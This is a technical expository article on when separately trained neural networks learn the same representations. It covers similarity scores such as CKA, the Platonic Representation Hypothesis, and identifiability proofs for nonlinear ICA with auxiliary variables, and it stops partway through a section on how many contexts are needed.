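# How the variety of training contexts affects whether separately trained models learn the same representations

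## What counts as a context, and when two representations count as the same

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers, which are the activations of its internal units. This list is the network's *representation* of the input. It is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so two units give a point on a plane, and the same geometry applies with several thousand. Representations of inputs with similar meanings tend to lie close together, and a direction in the space may correspond to a property of the inputs, such as size.

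Two networks trained separately, from different random starting weights or on different data about the same world, almost never end up with the same numbers, but they may still end up with the same arrangement of points. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one network along which inputs about larger things lie further out. If the other network also has a size direction, and there is a rule for finding it, the researcher can apply what they learned about the first network to the second instead of starting again.

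Two networks can perform equally well and still learn different representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each network a two-dimensional representation so that they could plot it. Photographs of the same class formed clusters, and trucks always landed next to automobiles. But trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same loss on new photographs (1.19 and 1.18).

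The variety of their training may explain when networks agree. A network that only has to tell which of two cities lies further north can discard longitude or keep it in any distorted form. To also answer questions about distances and angles, any network needs both coordinates. How well this intuition holds up depends on how one defines variety and agreement.

### Three kinds of context

Here, a *context* is anything that accompanies an input in training and changes what the model must predict about it. The evidence covers three kinds of context.

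One is the environment, or more generally the *auxiliary variable*. It comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), the problem of recovering independent hidden sources from data that mix them through an unknown nonlinear function. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, write the data as x = f(s), where s lists n hidden sources. They then add a second observed quantity, u, which changes the distributions of the sources. Once u is known, the sources are independent of one another:

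log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + q₂(s₂, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u)

The variable u can be the time of a measurement, the recent past of a recording, the sound or text that comes with an image, or a class label. Hyvärinen and colleagues train a network to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled u's. The network can do this only by learning how x depends on u.

Labels and next tokens are contexts of another kind. For an image classifier the context is the label attached to a photograph; for a language model it is the token (a word or piece of a word) that follows a passage. Practitioners usually call the passage itself "the context", but in the present terms the passage is the input. Nielsen and colleagues cover both cases with one formula. The model gives an input x a vector f(x), its *embedding*, and gives each possible output y a vector g(y), its *unembedding*. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the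 score of y, and the scores turn into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all outputs y′

The last kind of context is the task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a small world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and defined seven geometric tasks on it, such as computing the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks are trained to predict the answers in strings such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which identify cities by arbitrary code numbers and never include their coordinates. Every task uses the same cities, so Park can vary the number of tasks while holding the world fixed.

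Results about one kind of context do not carry over to another without argument. For example, a class label can be treated as either an auxiliary variable or an output to predict. When it is an auxiliary variable, the theory makes the strong assumption that independent sources underlie the data, and shows that the individual sources can be recovered. When it is an output, the theory needs no assumption about sources, but it relates two networks only to each other and does not establish whether either matches anything in the world. The number of contexts also depends on which kind is being counted. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts each token from some 50,000 options, which does not amount to training in 50,000 environments or on 50,000 tasks. For tasks, *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) contains a theorem and argues from it that representations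 converge as long as the tasks together span the space underlying the data.

### Degrees of sameness

The proofs concern *identifiability*. A family of models is identifiable when any two members that give the same distribution over data must have the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations. The class is needed because data almost never determine a representation completely. For example, an embedding f(x) = (2, 1) and an unembedding g(y) = (1, 3) give a score of 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. If we double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding, the score is 4·0.5 + 1·3, which is still 5. Every prediction stays the same, so the two models can't be distinguished with any amount of data. Replacing f by Af and g by the inverse transpose of A times g also preserves every score, for any invertible matrix A. For models of this form, identical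 predictions can therefore guarantee agreement only up to an invertible linear transformation. They do guarantee this under a *diversity condition*, which requires that the embeddings, and likewise the unembeddings, span the whole space.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines equivalence using groups of transformations. One first decides which changes do not matter, then calls two representations equivalent if such a change turns one into the other. As a toy example, suppose network A has two units. The first separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates small things from large ones.

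| Input | Network A | Permuted and doubled | Rotated | Stretched | Corners swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −1) | (−2, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, −4) | (2, 1) |
| horse | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (0.4, 2.2) | (2, 4) | (2, −1) |
| bicycle | (−2, −1) | (−2, −4) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−2, −4) | (−2, −1) |
| bus | (−2, 1) | (2, −4) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 4) | (−2, 1) |

**Identical** representations have the same numbers for every input. For example, another network would also put the cat at (2, −1), the horse at (2, 1), and so on. Separate training runs shouldn't be expected to produce identical representations, because the order of the units in a network is arbitrary.

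**Permuted and rescaled** representations have the same units in a different order, with all activations multiplied by the same factor. The first unit now encodes size instead of the second, but size is still encoded by a single unit. Nonlinear ICA has a similar guarantee. Hyvärinen and colleagues recover each source up to an invertible function of that source alone, which may stretch or bend the source's axis but never mixes it with another. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates this result with the reordering made explicit.

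**Rotated** representations keep all distances and angles, but single units lose their meaning. The table's example sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). No single unit measures size any more, but the direction (−0.8, 0.6) still does. The inner product of that vector with the cat's new position is −1, and with the horse's it is 1, the same sizes as before. The formal class, orthogonal transformations, also includes reflections.

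Two representations are **linearly equivalent** if an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other. The stretched column shows network A's representation with the second coordinate multiplied by four. A straight-line rule still recovers size, so the information and its direction stay the same, but the distances change. In network A, the cat is 2 units from the horse and 4 from the bicycle. After stretching, it is 8 from the horse and 4 from the bicycle, so its nearest neighbour has changed.

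**Same nearest neighbours** is usually the loosest standard that researchers apply, but two representations can meet a stricter standard and still fail this one. The stretched column is linearly equivalent to network A, yet every input has a different nearest neighbour. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves in general that linear equivalence does not guarantee the same neighbours, also by using an uneven scaling that changes which of two points is closer. The column with swapped corners keeps every input's nearest neighbour but is not linearly equivalent to network A. Because the cat and the horse have traded places, the two small things now sit at opposite corners of the rectangle, and so do the two large ones. No straight line separates small from large, so there is no longer a size direction.

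A match up to linear equivalence is enough in principle for the researcher with the size direction, because the direction also exists in the other network and a few paired examples will locate it. If the two networks only agree on which examples are neighbours, the other network isn't guaranteed to have such a direction.

Researchers disagree about whether linear equivalence *should* count as sameness. Raghu and co-workers argued that it should, since the next layer of the network can undo any linear transformation without altering the output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues replied in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that such transformations affect training even if they don't affect the output. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so a copy of a network with stretched activations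 will learn differently from then on. Both points seem right for different purposes, with linear equivalence suited to studying what can be read out of a finished network and the stricter standard to studying what further training will do to it.

### How researchers score similarity

Trained networks never match exactly under any of these standards, so researchers score how closely they match. Because coordinates from separate networks are not directly comparable, many scores are computed by measuring how similar the inputs are to one another inside each network, then comparing the two patterns. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

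The most common score of this type is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Feed the same n inputs to both networks. Write the representations from one as the rows of a matrix X and those from the other as the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. For network A and its stretched version the columns already average to zero, and the three products are diagonal matrices: XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 16 and 64, and YᵀX has 16 and 16. The numerator is 16² + 16² = 512. The denominator is √(16² + 4²) · √(16² + 64²) = 1,088. The CKA is 512/1,088, or about 0.47, for two representations that are linearly equivalent.

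Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives these two networks a perfect score. It finds a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has as many pairs as the smaller network has units. The usual score is the mean of these correlations, and applying an invertible linear transformation to either network's units does not change it.

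*Neighbour overlap* is a more local measure. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to compare vision models, with k = 10 and 1,000 images. With those settings, two unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in a hundred by chance.

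On the toy example the scores come out as follows.

| Score against network A | Permuted and doubled | Rotated | Stretched | Corners swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reordering, rotation and uniform scaling don't change any of the three scores, but the scores disagree after that. In the last two columns, CKA gives 0.94 to the network that has lost the size direction and 0.47 to the one that has kept it, which is the wrong order for anyone looking for that direction. CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in network A the split between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variation, so losing the size direction barely lowers the score. Variation in real networks is also concentrated in a few directions. When Kornblith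 and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different random starts, they found about ten shared directions in the last hidden layer, which had 64 units. A high CKA is therefore good evidence that two networks share their dominant directions, but weak evidence that they share the rest.

CCA can become uninformative when a network has at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score unchanged by linear transformations then generally comes out the same, whatever the networks have learned. In the toy example, which has only four inputs, almost any two three-unit networks would have a mean canonical correlation of 1. This problem doesn't affect the two classifiers with the displaced trucks, because they had only two dimensions and were compared on a whole test set of photographs. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, not far from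 the score for swapped corners.

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random starts, then used each similarity score to find which layer of one network most resembled a given layer of another. The correct match should be the layer in the same position. CKA picked that layer 99.3 per cent of the time, and mean canonical correlation 1.4 per cent. For Transformers, the design behind current language models, all the scores did reasonably well and the gap largely closed. These results are a fair reason to trust CKA for telling layers apart, but they don't show whether a particular direction is present in both networks.

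Whether a trend appears can depend on the choice of similarity score. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards agreement, even among models of the same type. They switched to neighbour overlap because they considered CKA too strict: exactly how similar two unrelated things are (their example is an orange and Bill Gates) may not matter. When they varied k, the number of neighbours counted, in a related score, the trend grew clearer as k shrank. They therefore measured agreement about which things are most similar, not about the layout of the whole space.

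Similarity scores also depend on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 sets of images and finds that a pair's similarity can change between sets, most of all for pairs with mid-range similarity. Scores depend on model size too, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this. Saying that two models are "80 per cent similar" therefore means little without knowing which score was used, on which inputs, and how large the models are.

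### The hypotheses at stake

Two empirical claims recur in this literature, and both come from Huh and colleagues, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The **Platonic Representation Hypothesis** is that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different types of data, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the claim is that sufficiently capable models recover the same account of the things that cast them. Huh and colleagues hold that models are alike because they represent the same world, rather than because they share the quirks of a common dataset.

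They also propose a candidate for the end point, derived for an idealised world in which every type of data carries complete information about the underlying events. There, certain learners that train on pairs of events occurring close together in time arrive at a representation in which the inner product of two inputs equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Two networks with the same inner products, up to a constant, differ at most by a rotation or reflection and a shift of origin. In its idealised form, the hypothesis therefore predicts a closer match than the linear equivalence that identical predictions can guarantee.

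Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis in two ways. Models can converge only as far as their data carry the same information (touch conveys shape but not colour). The argument also covers only systems that must do well at many tasks, because special-purpose systems can get by on shortcuts. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community thinks the hypothesis is obvious and the other half thinks it is obviously wrong.

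Huh and colleagues propose three mechanisms for this convergence, of which the **multitask scaling hypothesis** concerns variety of context. The other two are that larger models are better able to reach a common optimum and that deep networks favour simple solutions. The multitask hypothesis holds that there are "fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for some smaller number M, so training on more tasks should leave models with fewer ways to differ. Part of this is almost true by definition, because any representation that solves ten tasks also solves the first five. Adding tasks can therefore shrink the set of adequate representations but never enlarge it. The empirical claims are that the set shrinks by a useful amount, and that the remaining representations, or at least those that training finds, resemble one another by some reasonable score.

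Huh and colleagues use "task" broadly. They treat each training example and each training objective as an added constraint, and they regard predicting the next token as a large collection of tasks. An experimenter testing the hypothesis has to decide which of these to vary and whether to hold the total amount of data fixed.

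## Nonlinear ICA: the proof that varied contexts single out one set of latent variables

The multitask scaling hypothesis holds that adding tasks leaves fewer adequate representations. In nonlinear ICA, we can prove something similar about contexts. Infinitely many different representations fit the data from a single context perfectly, but when there are enough contexts and they differ in the right ways, only one representation does, apart from the order and scale of its coordinates.

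In the model x = f(s), an unknown function f mixes n independent sources s into n measurements x, and the task is to recover s from x alone. In a brain recording, for example, the sources might be separate centres of activity and the measurements the readings of sensors on the scalp. The function f can be any smooth, invertible function, where invertibility ensures that the mixing destroys no information.

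*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that if f is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, x determines the sources up to their order, scale, sign and offset. Gaussian sources are an exception because points drawn from independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. When f can be any smooth invertible function, ruling out Gaussian sources no longer helps.

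### Why a single context fails

Suppose we have the heights and weights of the adults in one town, and we give each person a score z equal to the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less. At every height the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z is independent of height. Height and z together determine weight. A learner could therefore report height and z as the two hidden sources, and no amount of data from this town would contradict it.

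But the learner could also have started from weight and scored people by their height percentile among those of equal weight, or started from any smooth combination of height and weight, such as weight divided by height squared. Each choice gives a different pair of independent candidate sources that reproduces the data exactly.

The general construction uses the conditional cumulative distribution function:

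g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

The new variable g(x₁, x₂) is independent of x₁ whatever the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂. Georges Darmois published this construction in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999 (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). With more variables, one keeps the first, replaces the second by its percentile given the first, the third by its percentile given the first two, and so on. Any observed variable can therefore be treated as one of the independent components. Forré states that every random vector with a positive density is a smooth mixture of independent sources, in infinitely many ways.

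Knowing the exact distribution of each source would not help either. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, describe a way to mix the sources without changing their joint distribution. It reshapes each source into a standard Gaussian, rotates the result, and undoes the reshaping. For example, if two independent sources are uniform between 0 and 1, reshaping sends the point (0.50, 0.84) to about (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation sends that to (−0.71, 0.71), and undoing the reshaping gives (0.24, 0.76). Doing this to every point yields two new variables that are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the original ones.

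This affects common generative models such as the variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates data by drawing a latent vector z from a distribution called the prior and passing it through a decoder network. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that no VAE is identifiable if its prior is the same for all data. With the usual Gaussian prior, one can rotate z and build the reverse rotation into the decoder's first step. The generated data stay the same, but every input gets a different latent vector.

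Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) state the problem in its most general form in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. For any invertible map v, applying the decoder f∘v to the latents v⁻¹(z) gives the same data as applying f to z. Recovering the latents therefore requires ruling out all but the harmless choices of v, either by restricting the decoder or by assuming more about the distribution of the latents.

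Restricting the decoder can identify the sources with just one context. Manring and Huang assume that f is real analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it around every point, and that the density of each source has a kink. Their main example is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its center. A real analytic map can't create or remove a kink, so any rearrangement of the sources must map kinks to kinks, which leaves only reordering, sign flips and shifts.

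They also measured agreement between separately trained networks. They trained ten networks from different random starts on the daily returns of 15 companies' shares from 1999 to 2026, matched the learned sources in each of the 45 pairs of networks, and averaged the absolute correlations. The average was 0.87 with a Laplace model of the sources and 0.52 with a Gaussian one. The true sources of share returns are unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the networks recovered them.

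Varied contexts are therefore not strictly necessary for agreement, but the alternative is fragile. Manring and Huang's theorem also covers a Laplace distribution with its tails cut off, yet in simulations with 15 known sources, the average correlation with the true sources was 0.48 for the truncated version and 0.97 for the full one. Their explanation is that on a bounded range a very smooth network can approximate the scrambling recipe arbitrarily closely, so the scrambled solutions fit almost as well as the correct one. A user of such methods must know something about the mixing function in advance.

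### What the auxiliary variable adds

Hyvärinen and colleagues leave the mixing function f unrestricted and assume more about the sources. The sources are independent within every context u, and their distributions change from one context to the next, while f stays the same. Adding a second town, where people are heavier for their height, especially if they are tall, shows why this helps. A score based on the first town's weight tables is independent of height there, but generally not in the second town. A false set of sources now has to be independent in both towns. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti give the same intuition for time series cut into segments. Each segment adds its own independence constraints, so the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of segments.

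The variable u cannot be a function of x. Suppose x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁. Then s₁ = u − s₂, so given u, each source determines the other and they cannot be independent. The context has to provide information that the input does not contain. The sources can still be dependent in the data pooled across contexts. If some contexts make every source more variable, large values of one source will tend to accompany large values of another in the pooled data, and the theory allows this.

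### The learning method and the proof

The network that has to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones computes n features h₁(x), …, hₙ(x) and the score

r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u)

It gives a pair the probability 1/(1 + exp(−r)) of being real. The features and the functions ψᵢ are both learned. The important restriction is that no term of the score contains more than one feature, which matches the assumption that the sources are independent given u.

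The proof shows that each feature in a perfectly trained network of this form depends on exactly one source. The proof is easiest to follow with two sources.

First, work out the best possible score. With unlimited data, the score of an ideal classifier equals the logarithm of how much more likely the pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones, which is log p(x | u) − log p(x). Rewriting these densities of x as densities of s brings in a correction for how much f stretches space at that point. The correction is the same in both terms and cancels. What remains is

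ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + ψ₂(h₂(x), u) = q₁(s₁, u) + q₂(s₂, u) − log p(s)

where qᵢ(sᵢ, u) is again the log density of source i in context u, and p(s) is the density of the sources over all contexts together.

Second, let y₁ and y₂ be the two features. The proof assumes that the map from x to the features is invertible, so the true sources are functions of y₁ and y₂: s₁ = v₁(y₁, y₂) and s₂ = v₂(y₁, y₂). The aim is to show that each v depends on only one of the y's.

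Third, differentiate both sides with respect to y₁ and then y₂. The left side vanishes, because neither of its terms contains both features. The right side gives

a₁q₁″ + a₂q₂″ + b₁q₁′ + b₂q₂′ = c

Here q₁′ and q₁″ are the first and second derivatives of q₁ with respect to its source, aᵢ is the product (∂vᵢ/∂y₁)(∂vᵢ/∂y₂), bᵢ is the mixed second derivative ∂²vᵢ/∂y₁∂y₂, and c comes from log p(s). At any fixed point, only the derivatives of q₁ and q₂ depend on u, while a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ and c do not.

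The fourth step is to compare contexts. One context gives one equation in the four unknowns a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, which has many solutions. Each further context adds an equation with the same unknowns and the same c. Subtracting the equation for one reference context from each of the others removes c and leaves zero on the right. If four of the resulting equations are independent, all four unknowns must be zero. This takes five contexts, the reference and four others.

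Finally, a₁ = 0 means that s₁ does not change with y₁ or does not change with y₂. It must change with one of them, or the map from features to sources would not be invertible. It also cannot depend on y₁ in one region and y₂ in another, because the map would not be invertible where the regions meet. So each source is an invertible function of one feature, and vice versa.

With n sources, the same argument applies to every pair of features. Each pair has 2n unknowns, so the proof needs 2n + 1 contexts.

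### The variability assumption

The fourth step works only if the equations really are independent, and the variability assumption guarantees this. For a point y = (y₁, …, yₙ) in the space of sources and a context u, collect the first and second derivatives of all the log densities in one vector of length 2n:

w(y, u) = (∂q₁/∂y₁, …, ∂qₙ/∂yₙ, ∂²q₁/∂y₁², …, ∂²qₙ/∂yₙ²)

The assumption is that for any y there exist 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, u₀, u₁, …, u₂ₙ, such that the 2n difference vectors

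w(y, u₁) − w(y, u₀), …, w(y, u₂ₙ) − w(y, u₀)

are linearly independent.

In other words, the contexts have to change the slope and the curvature of every source's log density, and no fixed linear equation may relate these 2n changes. The values of u that meet this condition may differ from one point y to another. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider all their assumptions weak or natural except this one.

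Some simple sources can never meet it, however many contexts there are. The relevant class is the *exponential family* of order k, in which the context acts on each source through k adjustable parameters:

log p(sᵢ | u) = λᵢ₁(u)·tᵢ₁(sᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)·tᵢₖ(sᵢ) + (a term without u) + (a term without sᵢ)

The context determines the weights λ but not the functions t, which are called the *sufficient statistics*. For example, a zero-mean Gaussian whose variance σ² depends on the context has order 1, with t(s) = −s²/2 and λ = 1/σ².

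With order 1, a change of context that alters λ by Δ changes the slope by Δ·t′(s) and the curvature by Δ·t″(s). For the Gaussian, these changes are −sΔ and −Δ. Their ratio at a given s is the same for every Δ, so each source contributes one independent direction of change instead of two. The difference vectors therefore span at most n dimensions, and 2n of them cannot be linearly independent. The variability assumption can hold with order 2 or more. For example, a source with log density −λ₁s² − λ₂s⁴ has two parameters that change the slope and curvature in different ratios, except at s = 0. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if these ratios differ at almost every point and the parameters vary independently across contexts, the assumption holds almost surely.

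For exponential families there is a separate theorem, which applies to order 1 as well. It asks for nk + 1 contexts u₀, …, uₙₖ. The changes in the parameters relative to u₀ form a square matrix with nk rows and nk columns, and this matrix has to be invertible. The theorem then guarantees less. The network recovers the sufficient statistics rather than the sources, and only up to a linear map:

(t₁₁(s₁), …, tₙₖ(sₙ)) = A·h(x) − c

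for some unknown matrix A and vector c, where h now has nk components. With variance-modulated Gaussians, the learned features are thus linear mixtures of the squares s₁², …, sₙ².

For order 1 a short proof exists that compares two models directly, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti sketch it. Suppose two models with different sources s and s̃ give the same distribution of x in every context. Write out the log density of x for each model and subtract the expression for a reference context. Everything that does not depend on the context disappears, including the correction for how the mixing function stretches space. Stacking the results for n further contexts gives

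L·t(s) = L̃·t̃(s̃) + constant

where L and L̃ are the matrices of parameter changes in the two models. If L is invertible, multiplying by its inverse shows that t(s) is a linear function of t̃(s̃), plus a constant.

### Three contexts that work and three that do not

For two zero-mean Gaussian sources, each of order 1, the theorem requires 2·1 + 1 = 3 contexts. The table compares two sets of three contexts, with the parameters λ = 1/σ².

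| | Variances | Parameters | Change from the first context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | – |
| | (4, 1) | (0.25, 1) | (−0.75, 0) |
| | (1, 4) | (1, 0.25) | (0, −0.75) |
| Set B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | – |
| | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| | (4, 4) | (0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, −0.75) |

In set A, the two rows of changes form an invertible matrix, with determinant 0.75² = 0.5625. In set B, the determinant is 0.5·0.75 − 0.5·0.75 = 0, so the theorem does not apply.

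The difference becomes concrete if one asks what a network must compute to tell the contexts apart. In set A, the log of the ratio between the densities in the second and first contexts is

log p(s | u₁) − log p(s | u₀) = 0.375·s₁² − log 2

So a network has to compute s₁² to distinguish these two contexts perfectly, and s₂² to distinguish the third from the first. In set B the corresponding ratios are 0.25·(s₁² + s₂²) − log 2 and 0.375·(s₁² + s₂²) − 2 log 2. Both depend only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so a network can do this task perfectly without representing the two sources separately.

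Rotating the true sources by 45 degrees gives a false pair, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. In set B the cloud of points is round in all three contexts and only its size changes, so the rotated pair is independent in every context and fits exactly as well as the true pair. In set A the covariance of the rotated pair is half the difference between the variances of s₂ and s₁, which is 0 in the first context, −1.5 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The second and third contexts therefore rule out the false pair. If someone pooled equal amounts of data from the three contexts and discarded the labels, these covariances would average to zero.

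Adding a fourth context with variances (8, 8) to set B would not help, nor would adding any number of contexts in which the two sources have equal variances. It also isn't enough for the variance of only one source to change across contexts, even by a lot. With variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (9, 1), the second column of the matrix is zero, and distinguishing the contexts requires s₁² but nothing about s₂. Other sets of contexts fall between A and B. Their matrices are invertible but nearly singular, which matters when the data are finite.

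The contexts may act on the mixing instead of the sources. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, point out that the two descriptions are interchangeable. In the second context of set A, we can say that s₁ has variance 4, or that s₁ keeps variance 1 and the context doubles it before f mixes it with s₂. Both descriptions give the same data and the same guarantee. In a medical study, the first corresponds to scanning patients with different conditions, and the second to examining one patient's condition by several diagnostic methods.

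### Time-contrastive learning and the identifiable VAE

Two years earlier, *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced a simpler form of the same idea, called *time-contrastive learning*. The method cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each data point comes from. The segment number is the context. The task is useless in itself, but the network can do it well only if its last hidden layer encodes what distinguishes the distributions of the segments, as in the example with set A.

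For sources of order 1, Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that this layer equals the sufficient statistics up to an invertible linear map, provided that the matrix of parameter changes has rank n. If the sufficient statistics are also independent of one another in the pooled data, linear ICA can then separate them. The signs lost in squaring can be recovered in principle, because the surface where sᵢ = 0 divides the input space into two halves, and one half can be assigned a plus and the other a minus. They acknowledge that this last step may be very hard in practice.

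If some sources have the same distribution in every segment, a smaller network recovers only the sources whose distributions change. The guarantee that separately trained networks will agree therefore covers only the aspects of the world that vary across contexts.

The *identifiable VAE* of Khemakhem and colleagues applies the idea to generative models. It replaces the VAE's fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z | u) that depends on the context, under which each latent variable has an exponential-family distribution. A rotation of the latents can go undetected in an ordinary VAE, but here it would have to preserve the prior in every context. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data rather than distinguishing real from shuffled pairs. The theory also covers noisy observations and fewer latent variables than observed ones, which the earlier proofs mostly did not. The latents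 are again recoverable up to a linear map of their sufficient statistics, and in many families this map only reorders them. The exceptions are, roughly, families in which the context changes only the mean.

### What follows for separately trained networks

These theorems imply that separately trained networks learn matching features, although none was written to explain why networks agree. If two networks both meet the conditions of the general theorem, each feature in either network is an invertible function of one source. Features of the two networks that correspond to the same source are therefore invertible functions of each other.

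The two networks can even train on entirely different collections of contexts. If the sources and the mixing function are the same in both collections, and each collection is varied enough, both networks recover the same sources. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis similarly explains agreement between models by the world they share.

The resulting match is stricter than linear equivalence because no feature mixes two sources, but looser because each feature may be a nonlinear function of its source. Suppose every source follows a standard Gaussian over the pooled data, and one network's features are the sources s themselves while the other's are s + s³. Both networks meet the theorem's standard perfectly, yet the correlation between s and s + s³ is 4/√22, or about 0.85, so their mean canonical correlation would also be 0.85. A linear similarity score can therefore understate this kind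 of agreement. In the order-1 case, two networks that recover the same sufficient statistics are linearly equivalent and score 1.

When the conditions fail, different representations fit the data equally well, but the theory doesn't imply that separate training runs will learn different ones. Some other influence, such as the bias toward simple functions that Huh and colleagues propose for deep networks, might still lead every run to the same solution. In the share-price experiment, no such influence was strong enough to bring the networks with Gaussian sources into close agreement.

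### What the proof assumes that training lacks

The theorems concern an ideal learner, and their assumptions include infinite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither Hyvärinen and colleagues nor Khemakhem and colleagues provide finite-sample guarantees.

They also assume that the network is flexible enough to represent the best possible score and that training finds it. In practice, gradient descent stops short of that. VAEs have a further gap, as Manring and Huang point out, because training maximises a lower bound that equals the true likelihood only if the encoder's estimate of the latent variables is exact. Manring and Huang's truncated Laplace sources show that an almost perfect fit may not be good enough.

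The general theorem requires the learned features to be an invertible function of the input, which ordinary networks don't guarantee. This may be the least worrying assumption. Hyvärinen and colleagues ran simulations with five sources, about 65,000 data points and a random three-layer network as the mixing function. They did not force the features to be invertible, but after applying linear ICA to them, they still recovered the sources about as well as time-contrastive learning did. They conjecture that invertibility of the features is necessary only for the proof.

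The world's mixing function has to be invertible too, and this condition is harder to meet. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of pictures that contain two indistinguishable objects. Swapping the objects changes the sources but not the picture, so no learner can tell which is which.

The assumption that the sources are independent given the context is probably the furthest from ordinary training data. For example, if the context is the label "dog" and the hidden variables include the animal's height and leg length, the two remain dependent within that context because tall dogs have long legs. Work on *causal representation learning* allows the hidden variables to influence one another. In the most general result that Reizinger and colleagues discuss, the learner can still recover each variable up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear rescaling, but it needs a separate intervention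 on each one. Experimenters can sometimes arrange this, for instance by silencing one gene at a time, but photographs and text from the internet are not sorted by intervention.

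## How many contexts are needed, and how they must differ

The general theorem for nonlinear ICA requires 2d + 1 contexts for d sources, so 100 sources need 201 contexts. Other theorems require far fewer contexts because they assume more about how the sources mix. For some of them, the number of contexts does not grow with the number of sources. In the table, d is also the number of variables to recover, and n is reserved for the number of data points.

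| Setting | Contexts | With d = 100 | What the contexts determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICA, any smooth invertible mixing | 2d + 1 | 201 | Each source, up to a reshaping of its axis |
| Linear ICA, Gaussian sources | 2 | 2 | Each source, up to scale |
| Hidden causes, linear mixing, one variable changed per context | d | 100 | Each variable, up to scale, and the causal graph |
| The same, several variables changed per context | 2⌈log₂ d⌉ | 14 | The same |
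| Observed variables that cause one another, nonlinear | 3 | 3 | The causal graph and each noise term, up to a reshaping |

### What the smaller counts assume

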